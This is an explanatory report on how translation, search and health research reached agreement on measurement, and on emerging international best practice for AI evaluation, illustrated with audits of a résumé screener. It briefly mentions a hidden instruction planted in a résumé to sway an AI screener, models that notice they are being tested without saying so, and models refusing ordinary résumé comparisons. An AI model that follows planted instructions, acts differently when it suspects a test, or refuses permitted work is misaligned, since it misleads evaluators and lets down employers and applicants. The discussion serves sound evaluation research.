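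By the early 2020s, the comparisons clearly favoured learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained on earlier human ratings. Such a metric can treat "pills" and "tablets" as near-synonyms. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used Microsoft's human ratings to test metrics on 3,344 pairs of translation systems. COMET's scores matched people's preferences in 83.4% of the pairs and BLEU's in 74.6%. The paper advised researchers to stop using BLEU and concluded that relying on it alone had held back better translation models. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) gave the same advice in its subtitle, "Stop Using BLEU".

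### How slowly practice changed

Researchers had ignored such evidence for years. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used only BLEU, with no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. Researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences, other than the papers that introduced them.

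Marie and colleagues suspect that people kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. Some reviewers also expected BLEU, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric without it. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from previous work to compare with their own. But the old scores were often not comparable. Marie and colleagues raised one system's BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8 by changing only how they split up the text and its punctuation.

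When practice did change, the evidence soon changed too. The table shows how closely some metrics agreed with human ratings in the last two rounds. The 2025 figures come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which reproduces WMT's results. The judge was GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. The metric chrF works like BLEU but matches sequences of characters.

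| | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2025 | Systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | Not given |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 |

In WMT's 2025 round, BLEU ranked translation systems better than COMET did, three years after WMT's organisers told people to stop using BLEU. One reason is that some developers had tuned their systems to score well on metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned, COMET's score rose to 0.770, level with BLEU's 0.769. The 2025 round also had longer and harder texts and many new languages, so the earlier advice may have been right for the systems and languages of its time.

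Judging the metrics is itself difficult. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that outliers had produced false confidence in some metrics. If one of ten systems is terrible, almost any metric will score it low, and the metric's correlation with human ratings will look high even if it can't distinguish the other nine. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers have no clear definition of which metric "best emulates" human raters, and that different ways of measuring agreement with human raters rank the metrics differently.

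Some developers now respond quickly to WMT's yearly results. In September 2026, the AI company Cohere cited the 2025 results in *North Small Translate* (2026) as its reason for using a language model as judge instead of two learned metrics. That choice suits Cohere's purpose of comparing systems. The 2025 results gave less reason to use a language model to find bad passages in a single document, because language models did poorly on passages that year. They did much better on passages in the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, though WMT had changed how it measured agreement.

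Tencent also uses language models as judges, with a scoring guide it developed. Its method's agreement with human ratings averaged 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the same underlying model in WMT's official results, so the guide seems to add very little. Neither company chose BLEU as its main metric, though two company reports can't show what most researchers do.

WMT bases its official ranking of translation systems on human evaluation rather than automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) provides an automatic ranking to help participants write their papers, but warns that a human evaluation will replace it because human evaluation is more reliable.

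### TREC and shared test collections

Researchers who build search systems agreed much earlier, on a procedure rather than a metric. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared ways of indexing documents. He used a fixed set of 1,400 papers, more than 200 questions, and a record of which papers were relevant to each question. His procedure, which became known as the Cranfield method, lets anyone with these three things test a new search system without recruiting new users.

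In 1992 NIST scaled it up by launching the Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC. Participants receive the same documents and topics, and each returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. The early collections held more than half a million documents, so judging all of them for 50 topics would have taken over 25 million decisions.

NIST avoided this by pooling. For each topic, it typically merged the top 100 documents from each system, and an assessor judged only those. Thirty systems could contribute at most 3,000 documents per topic, but they usually contributed far fewer because their lists overlapped. NIST counted every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

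Pooling misses relevant documents. In 1998 the computer scientist Justin Zobel estimated that TREC's pools had found at most 50% to 70% of them, though he concluded that the pools could still be used to compare systems reliably. The main danger is that a new kind of system will be underrated because it gets no credit for relevant documents that earlier systems missed.

Assessors also disagree about which documents are relevant to a search. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had two more assessors judge documents that a first assessor had already judged, for about 50 topics. Two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. But when Voorhees ranked the search systems using different assessors' judgements, the rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.94, which means that two rankings put about 97% of pairs of systems in the same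 order on average.

Assessors who disagree about which documents are relevant can still agree on which system is better, because a strict assessor tends to be strict with every system. Suppose a generous assessor finds seven relevant documents in one system's top ten and five in another's, while a strict assessor finds four and three. Their scores differ, but both rate the first system higher. Voorhees's result therefore supports using TREC to compare systems, but not treating a system's score as a measure of how well it will satisfy users.

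Organisers in Japan, Europe and India later set up their own exercises modelled on TREC. People in the field still use many metrics, since some searchers want one good answer and others, such as patent lawyers, want every relevant document. They could agree on the test material and how to judge it without settling which metric to use.

Sharing a procedure didn't ensure that people used it well. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of published results on TREC collections and found no measurable overall improvement, although many papers had reported one. Researchers had compared their new systems with weak ones, often worse than the median system in the original TREC exercise. Because the collections were shared, Armstrong and his colleagues could at least detect the problem.

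### COSMIN and core outcome sets

Health researchers often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as pain, fatigue and disability, with many competing questionnaires for each. COSMIN, an initiative that researchers in Amsterdam began in 2005, helps them choose. Like the OECD, it maintains a catalogue, which is a database of systematic reviews of measurement instruments. It also worked out how to judge the evidence for an instrument.

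COSMIN reached agreement through a Delphi study, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. They rate each proposal and explain their ratings, and the organisers then report the results and send out revised proposals. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind. COSMIN invited 91 experts in fields such as statistics, psychology and medicine, and 43 took part. It ran four rounds and required 67% of the panel to agree.

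The panel first had to agree on vocabulary, because researchers had been using words such as "reliability" in different ways. Support for the names of the properties ranged from 74% to 88%, except for "structural validity", which COSMIN kept even though it got only 56%. The panel also agreed on standards for studies of each property, which COSMIN turned into a checklist.

A Delphi panel's 67% threshold is weaker than the standards bodies' definition of consensus, which rules out sustained opposition from any important group. Under that threshold, a third of the panel can object in every round without stopping a proposal.

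People applied the agreed checklist inconsistently. When 88 raters used it on 75 published studies, 61% of its items had a kappa below 0.40, so agreement on them was not far above chance. COSMIN's researchers attributed this partly to items that required subjective judgement and partly to raters being used to other standards. They have since revised the checklist.

Even when researchers agree on how to judge questionnaires, their trials can measure different outcomes. If one arthritis trial reports pain and another reports swollen joints, researchers cannot combine their results. A core outcome set is a minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure. Arthritis researchers agreed on one in the early 1990s, well before COSMIN. The COMET Initiative (unrelated to the translation metric) has promoted such sets since 2010.

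The two initiatives then worked together on how to choose an instrument for each outcome. They invited 481 experts to another Delphi study, and 95 completed the first round. This time, consensus required at least 70% of the panel to agree and fewer than 15% to disagree. Under the resulting guideline, researchers define the outcome, find existing instruments, assess their quality and then choose which to use, preferably one per outcome.

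The share of trials that use a core outcome set varies widely between areas of health. Jamie Kirkham and colleagues found in 2017 that 81% of 143 trials in rheumatoid arthritis reported the full set. A 2021 review by Karen Hughes and colleagues found that uptake ranged from no trials in gout to 82% of trials elsewhere. The quality of the sets may explain some of this variation, but incentives probably matter too. American and European drug regulators recommend the main rheumatoid arthritis outcomes, so a company that wants its drug approved has a strong reason to measure them.

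### Conditions for agreement

The three fields had different advantages.

| Condition | Translation | Search | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criterion for judging measures or systems | Human ratings | Assessors' judgements of relevance | Rarely available |
| Common test material | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Recurring exercise | Every year | Every year | Occasional panels |
| Criteria agreed before ranking | Partly, with frequent changes | Largely | Yes |
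| Body that can require use | Reviewers, who often favoured BLEU | NIST, for participants | Regulators, funders and journals |

No field had all five, and each condition suggests something different for people who evaluate whether AI is trustworthy.

Some properties of AI systems have an outside criterion, meaning evidence independent of the metrics that can show which metric is right. If Ana hides an instruction in a résumé, the employer's screener either follows it or doesn't, so she can check which robustness test best predicts what happens with new résumés. Fairness has no criterion that everyone accepts. Evaluators could collect human ratings of fairness, as WMT does for translation, but averaging works best when the differences between raters are random errors. If six union members judge screeners by selection rates and four recruiters judge them by error rates, the average will depend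 mostly on who was on the panel.

Evaluators could adapt Voorhees's experiment to find out how much this matters. They could have the union members and the recruiters rate the same screeners separately, then rank the fairness metrics by their agreement with each group. If both rankings put the same metric first, the two groups could adopt it without agreeing on what fairness is. If the rankings differ, the evaluators will know they need more than one metric.

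Common test material is easier to arrange. AI evaluators already share many benchmarks, though developers may have trained their models on the public ones. WMT reduces this problem by using new texts each year. For hiring, evaluators could regularly write new pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design, as Castleman and colleagues did. These pairs would test accuracy. Evaluators could also use pairs of equally qualified candidates to test for one kind of bias. Neither kind of pair would show how a screener treats the actual mix of applicants to a particular employer.

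AI evaluators have also begun to hold recurring exercises. The government institutes in NAAIMES have run several joint tests, and NIST runs volunteered models on secret data. These exercises mainly compare models or test procedures, whereas WMT's metrics task compares metrics. In an equivalent for fairness, people would submit metrics to be tried on screeners with known biases. The organisers would have to choose which biases to build in, so they could learn which metric best detects unequal error rates but not whether unequal error rates are the right concern. They would also need to repeat the exercise, since COMET's lead over BLEU did not last.

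Agreeing on criteria before ranking the instruments makes it harder for people to choose criteria that favour their own product. A vendor whose screener has equal error rates across groups but unequal selection rates will prefer metrics of error. Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmarks could serve as a first draft of the criteria, and a Delphi panel could then show whether vendors, regulators and people affected by AI also accept it. COSMIN needed only 43 experts and written questionnaires, so cost is not a major obstacle. Its experience also suggests that evaluators should test whether different people apply the checklist in the same way.

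Governments and large customers can require a metric, as New York City already does for hiring. Such a requirement is useful only if somebody keeps reviewing it. If a regulator had followed WMT's advice in 2022 and made COMET compulsory, by 2025 it would have been enforcing a metric that ranked systems less accurately than BLEU did. The arrangement in arthritis research is more flexible, because regulators recommend outcomes and researchers can keep revising the list.

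### Whether these fields measured simpler things

People disagreed a good deal about translation quality, relevance and pain, which weakens the objection that these are simpler than trustworthiness and so reveal little about AI. *Hy-MT3* reports that when ten professional annotators gave 651 translations scores out of 100, their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The average annotator's scores favoured the same translation as the experts' final verdict in only 54.7% of pairs. TREC's assessors disagreed about more than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. Pain and fatigue are constructs, and nobody can check a patient's answer against the real amount of pain.

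The objection holds for "trustworthiness" as a whole, because trustworthiness combines several properties that people weigh differently. Health researchers avoided a similar problem by choosing outcomes for one condition at a time and measuring each separately, rather than trying to agree on a single score for health. AI evaluators could likewise draw up a short list of outcomes that every audit of a hiring tool should report, and leave other uses of AI to other panels.

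The interests of the people involved also conflict more, and this difference is harder to overcome. A translator and a reader both want an accurate translation, and a doctor and a patient both want the pain to stop. But an applicant wants a fair chance at a job, while the employer may mainly want to fill it cheaply. Drug companies have their own interests too, yet regulators still get them to report agreed outcomes, including ones that may make a drug look bad.

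Who takes part also affects what a panel agrees on. OMERACT, the group behind much of the work on arthritis outcomes, began inviting patients to its conferences in 2002. Patients pointed out that fatigue was a major part of their illness, but the core set of measures that researchers had agreed on a decade earlier did not include it. In 2006 OMERACT recommended measuring fatigue in future rheumatoid arthritis trials. A panel of employers and auditors might agree just as readily on how to test résumé screeners, and miss a problem that rejected applicants could have pointed out.

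## Best practice and what evaluators have agreed on

AI evaluators have started writing down shared rules for testing, as health researchers did for questionnaires. Several of these documents have "best practice" in their titles, but readers can't tell from the phrase how much evidence supports a rule or whether anyone has to follow it.

### Best practice, common practice, standards and law

| Status of a practice | What gives it that status | Example |
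|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Most people do it | Scoring translations with BLEU in the 2010s |
| Best practice | People recommend it because they believe it works better than the known alternatives | Adjusting prompts on different items from the ones behind the final score |
| Voluntary standard | A recognised body publishes it for others to adopt | The ISO/IEC vocabulary for trustworthiness |
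| Legal requirement | A law compels people to follow it | New York City's bias audit |

One practice can have several of these statuses. Reporting the impact ratio, for example, is a legal requirement in New York City and could become common practice elsewhere without being the best way to test for fairness.

People who write guidance can be unsure which practices count as best practice. When NIST published its draft testing guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, it asked readers which of its practices were existing best practices and which were only emerging.

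### Eight points of consensus

Much of the international agreement on how to test AI comes from NAAIMES, the network of government bodies that ran the joint tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later published a list of points on which the members agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives eight:

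- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should report their methods and reasons, so that others can repeat the work.
- They should test a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
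- They should make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, for example by estimating uncertainty and using realistic set-ups.
- They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

Hardly anyone would argue against these practices, so it isn't surprising that ten governments agreed to them. Following them would still change evaluation a good deal, because few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed estimated uncertainty, and most results in the Evaluation Cards audit were reported without a setting needed to repeat the test.

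All eight points concern how to plan, run or report an evaluation. None specifies a metric or a minimum score for systems to reach.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" and notes that it reflects many of the American centre's own efforts, including the draft testing guide. The agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that the rules are good, because most of the institutes may have started from one member's draft rather than arriving at the same rules separately. However, a committee needs a text to discuss, and the American draft was an obvious one to use.

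The process also falls short of the standards bodies' definition of consensus, which requires an effort to take everyone's views into account. Government institutes, researchers and companies took part in San Diego. Job applicants, patients and others whom AI systems affect had at most an indirect say. China, whose companies make many of the leading open models, isn't a member.

### Five open questions

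The same post lists five questions that the San Diego meeting left open:

- Should evaluators use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm?
- What should they prioritise when money, people and time are short?
- What should they share, and what should they keep back?
- How flexible should templates for evaluation reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

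UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that members have since published to some of these questions. France's institute, INESIA, recommends starting from the decision that the evaluation will inform and asking what result would change it. For example, an employer who will buy a résumé screener only if it rejects qualified women no more often than qualified men should compare those rejection rates first. If a small test shows that the screener rejects qualified women far more often, the employer can stop there. INESIA also suggests light testing at the start to find out whether a longer study is worthwhile.

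Singapore's institute addressed the question about systems. It advises evaluators to build realistic test environments, choose metrics that measure both the outcome and how the system reached it, and score with a combination of fixed rules, judge models and people. For the screener, that would mean testing the software that reads the files and sorts the applicants, since a good language model can still reject an applicant because another program garbled the résumé.

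In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should share material that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards only with recipients they trust, such as the developer or a government institute.

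The institute also recommends keeping some test items secret so that developers can't train models on them. A developer could still use the released items to generate similar practice questions, so the institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the test to reduce this risk much. It doesn't specify the proportion. Two of the network's aims conflict here, because withholding more items keeps the test useful for longer but lets other evaluators repeat less of it.

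Canada's post also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

That warning is useful, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that two models are equally good. Suppose a third model scores 89 on the same questions by correctly answering all 83 that the first model got right and six more. Its interval, 81% to 94%, overlaps with the first model's. Yet the two models differ on only six questions, and the third model got all six right. If neither model were better, one of them would get all six right about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). When two models answer the same questions, evaluators should compare them question by question.

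The Canadian institute goes little further than the San Diego meeting did on the flexibility of templates. It considers templates useful but wants them flexible enough for different evaluations, and it warns that too much standardisation could encourage developers to game the tests.

### From an objective to a benchmark

In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul and completed *Best Practice*, a guide to automated evaluation. It is for third-party evaluators, who don't work for the developer and aren't on the buyer's staff, and it assumes they will use existing tests. Ana and Ben, the auditors of the résumé screener, are close to the guide's intended readers.

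They would first write down why they are doing the evaluation, then define the construct and explain why the test measures it. The guide uses hiring to show how business aims affect the choice of metric. An employer who fears missing good candidates should care most about recall, the share of qualified applicants who advance. One who wants to avoid interviewing unsuitable people should care about precision, the share of advancing applicants who are qualified. In the records of the 400 applicants, the screener's recall is 60% and its precision is 80%. Under the guide, evaluators should connect their metric to their objective, but the employer still has to decide whether recall or precision matters more.

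Showing that a test measures the construct is harder than the instruction suggests. NIST lists "How can evaluation designers and practitioners develop construct validity?" among its open questions for researchers. An evaluator can follow the guide by giving a clear rationale for the test and discussing its limits, even if the rationale is wrong.

The next step is to survey public benchmarks. A catalogue would help here, and the guide points readers to two collections of ready-made tests, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. For each candidate, evaluators should record what it claims to measure, read some of the items, and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard. They should also consider whether it has enough varied items and whether models may have trained on them. NAAIMES thus expects evaluators to investigate a listed benchmark before they use it, whereas someone who filters the OECD's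 catalogue by "fairness" could easily choose from the results without these checks.

NAAIMES also warns that automated scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. For example, a program can count how many skills from the job description appear in a résumé much more easily than it can judge whether the applicant would do the job well. Evaluators should therefore decide whether to automate the grading rather than assume it from the start.

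### Designing the test and tuning the prompt

The protocol is the full set of operating decisions, including the items, prompts, settings and scoring. To keep it comparable between models, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. An identical prompt is fair for testing how models respond to that prompt, but it may hide what a model can do if the prompt suits that model badly.

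Elicitation, or adjusting prompts and settings to show what a model can do, can inflate a score by chance. Suppose Ana tries 20 wordings of her instructions on the same 200 pairs of résumés, and all 20 are equally good. In the earlier example, the screener's score on her pairs averaged 70% and varied by about 2.2 points from run to run. The best of 20 runs would score about 74% on average. If Ana reported that score, she would be crediting a better prompt with about four points that came from chance.

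The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another. NAAIMES lists failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

There is a strong reason to separate the data, but the suggested percentages can make the final score much less precise. If Ana tunes on 150 of her pairs and reports on the other 50, the standard error of her final score doubles from 3.2 points to 6.5. The split removes an error of about four points but leaves a margin of about 13 points either way. According to a footnote in the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of items usually matters more. With 2,000 pairs, Ana could tune on the same 150 and keep nearly all the rest for the final score.

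Evaluators should also record the settings that affect a model's answers, including the temperature, the amount of reasoning, the company hosting the model and whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards could matter even in a harmless test, since a model with them on might refuse to compare two people's résumés.

### Judges, logs and uncertainty

When a language model grades the answers, NAAIMES wants evaluators to compare its grades with people's on a representative sample. They can also use several judges, or a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones. Suppose a judge model passes 80% of 1,000 answers. People also grade 100 of these answers, chosen at random, and pass 75 of them, while the judge passes 82. In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the judge's excess leniency on the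 sample:

corrected pass rate = 80% − (82% − 75%) = 73%

This corrects the average, but some individual answers will still have the wrong grade. NAAIMES also sets no minimum level of agreement between the judge and people, so one evaluator might reject a judge that another would accept.

Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the judge's logs, the code version and every relevant setting. They should start with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a large one. Evaluators who read the logs can find that a model misunderstood the instructions, found the answers online or noticed that it was being tested. NAAIMES adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem.

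One useful debugging tip is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, which may mean that a host is running a faulty or compressed version of the model. But an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores differ will tend to miss errors that make them match. Evaluators' scores would then converge on the developer's without becoming more accurate. Investigating a few matching results as well would reduce this risk.

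Final results should come with a standard error or an interval. The guide's glossary also describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations, but none of the guide's steps includes it. In preregistration, researchers decide on and record their approach before they collect data. This would make it harder for Ana to calculate five fairness metrics and report only the one her client likes.

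### What the guide leaves out

NAAIMES limited the guide to a fairly narrow kind of test, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents, although many of the same practices apply to them;
- assessments that need expert judgement;
- studies of how much a model helps people do a task;
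- open-world evaluations, which try models on messy real-world tasks;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

The last exclusion matters a good deal for trustworthiness. A screener's ability to identify the better of two candidates is a capability, but several of the properties in official definitions of trustworthy AI concern behaviour, such as whether the screener tends to prefer men or to reveal applicants' private details. The most detailed international agreement on testing therefore covers these properties only by analogy. Much of its advice still applies. For example, Ana should separate her tuning and reporting data whether she is testing accuracy or bias.

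Leaving out interpretation probably made the guide easier to agree on, since members didn't have to decide what score is good enough for which purpose. An employer who is told that the screener picked the better candidate 70% of the time, give or take six points, still has to decide whether to use it. That depends on how well the employer's recruiters do and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

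After the Seoul meeting, members planned to agree on further practices, especially for agents, where the joint tests have given them plenty of material.

### NIST's drafts

NIST AI 800-2, the American draft that the international guide builds on, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. It has three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff at developers, buyers and independent evaluators. The international guide follows the first two parts closely and leaves most of the third to NIST.

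The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The international guide still cited NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since. The network therefore based its completed guide on a document that NIST may still revise. For instance, if NIST accepted the civil rights groups' request for tests of disparate impact, the two documents would differ.

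In November 2026, NIST published another draft, Special Publication 2400-801, on uplift, one of the subjects the international guide excludes. Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to what people can do. Researchers usually measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing the two groups. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

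A benchmark can't measure this, because a model may score well alone and still be little help to its users. Suppose 100 recruiters each have to choose the better of two candidates. Of the 50 who work alone, 35 choose correctly, and of the 50 who use a language model, 39 do:

uplift = 78% − 70% = 8 percentage points

The standard error of that difference is about nine points, so the model may have made no difference. Reducing it to three points would take about 420 recruiters in each group. People are much more expensive than test items, which helps explain why evaluators rely so heavily on benchmarks even when they want to know about uplift. The same design can measure dangerous help, such as whether a model enables novices to carry out steps towards a biological weapon, but researchers then need a safe substitute for the real task.

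"SI" in the draft's title stands for "super intelligence". The NIST centre that writes these documents began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it was called CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the full name. The change apparently follows the September order that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence".

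Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST now applies the term to systems already on sale, which complicates agreement on vocabulary. A Kenyan or French evaluator could reasonably think a guide to "SI-driven uplift" is about machines that don't exist yet.

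CAISSI's official tasks also include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Every government promotes its own interests in standards work, and a country's desire for influence doesn't make its methods less sound. But if other members adopt American practices mainly to keep the United States in the network, they will have converged on those practices for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

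### 730 recommendations

Evaluators have plenty of advice to draw on. To design their Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers, an average of 14 per paper, and interviewed ten people with a stake in evaluation. Many of the recommendations presumably overlap, but the list is too long for anyone to keep in mind while running a test.

Some of the advice also conflicts. Publishing the test items lets others check a result, but it also lets developers train on those items. Giving every model the same prompt makes the procedure uniform, but it shows less of what each model can do than adjusting the prompt would. Others need a long report to repeat the work, but a short one is more useful to a minister or a hospital manager.

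Evaluators can resolve some of these conflicts without giving up either aim, for example by publishing a short summary with a technical appendix, or by releasing sample items and keeping the rest private. In other conflicts, evaluators have to choose based on the purpose of the evaluation, and counting the papers on each side wouldn't settle the question. If 40 papers recommend a uniform prompt and 12 recommend adjusting it, the 12 may still be right for an evaluator who wants to know the worst a skilled criminal could do with a model.

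### European and international standards

The European Union has gone furthest towards making such practices mandatory. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

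According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model's performance in the test rather than a fault in the method. Ana's test lacks internal validity if her software cuts off long answers and marks them wrong. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, which it may not if she wrote résumés for office jobs and the employer is hiring welders.

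These duties go further than the network's voluntary guide because a company that signs the code has to demonstrate validity. But the duties don't specify a metric or how much evidence is enough. The phrase "state of the art" could also give voluntary guidance some legal weight. If European officials treated the network's guide as a description of the state of the art, a company that tuned its prompts on its final test items might have trouble defending the result.

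The Act handles hiring tools separately, as high-risk systems. Once its rules for them apply, providers will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't name the metrics, so the vendor might advertise the screener's precision of 80% and argue that its recall of 60% wasn't relevant.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including ones on accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has formally accepted a standard, regulators will presume that a system meeting it also meets the legal duties it covers. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it is adequate, so a voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory in practice. CEN and CENELEC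 missed the original deadline of April 2025.

In 2022, ISO and IEC published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine learning models classify things. It can ensure that two auditors calculate precision and recall in the same way, but it can't determine which of the two the employer should prefer, and language models do many things besides classification. A 2026 NIST report still lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards. It also sketches a way to find out whether AI standards achieve their goals, which is sensible to plan early because companies that have paid to comply with a standard have a reason to oppose changing it.

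### Who does the testing

Evaluators can also agree on who should test a system and on what terms. In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

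- The evaluating organisation should be independent. AI companies shouldn't own it, have other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may redact only certain sensitive material, and only within a time limit.
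- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators should have funding that survives such results.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

These conditions go well beyond Canada's advice to disclose conflicts of interest. An employer who reads the disclosure learns that the screener's vendor paid Ana, but not whether the payment influenced her. Banning payments that depend on the result removes one of the main ways a payment could influence her.

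Some signatories run evaluation organisations that could gain work if companies accepted the letter's conditions. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, and some would also restrict the signatories' own business. The letter says that "far more work" is needed, but that some evaluators have begun to adopt a related standard, AEF-1.

The second condition is unusual because its premise is that readers should know when evaluators disagree. If three teams test a model and one finds a danger that the others missed, a joint report might reduce the finding to a cautious sentence, while separate reports would let outsiders examine the evidence. Evaluators who accept this condition agree on a procedure but can still reach different conclusions.

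### A framework nobody outside can compare

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework follows an executive order signed in June and that companies can choose whether to take part. The White House didn't disclose the metrics or when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

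Secrecy is reasonable for parts of such a framework. Published test items on hacking could help attackers, and developers could train their models on them. Canada allows for both concerns in its advice but still asks evaluators to explain what they measured and how. The White House could have named its metrics without releasing any test items. Because it didn't, a British or Singaporean institute can't tell from public information whether its hacking tests are better or worse, and comparing methods can't produce agreement on one that outsiders haven't seen. Governments may share more in private, but academics and smaller countries would still have nothing to compare.

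### Whether two evaluators must get the same number

Suppose Ana and Ben both follow the July guide exactly. They test the screener's language model on new pairs of résumés and report how often it picks the better candidate.

Ana wants to find out how well the model can do this task, so she tries several prompts, allows the model more reasoning, and chooses the best combination using separate tuning data. Ben wants to find out how well the screener works as sold, so he keeps the vendor's prompt and settings. Each then scores 500 pairs that neither has used before. Ana reports 84% and Ben reports 70%.

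The gap is more than five times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance. Neither evaluator has broken a rule. Under the guide, evaluators should fit the elicitation to the objective, and both have documented what they did. The British and American institutes' scores on the joint reading test differed for a similar reason.

Agreeing on the objective would remove this difference but leave others. Suppose Ana and Ben move on to a coding agent and both run each task three times. The agent has a 70% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. They could combine the results in several ways:

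| What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 70% |
| At least two of three attempts succeed | 78% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 97% |
| All three attempts succeed | 34% |

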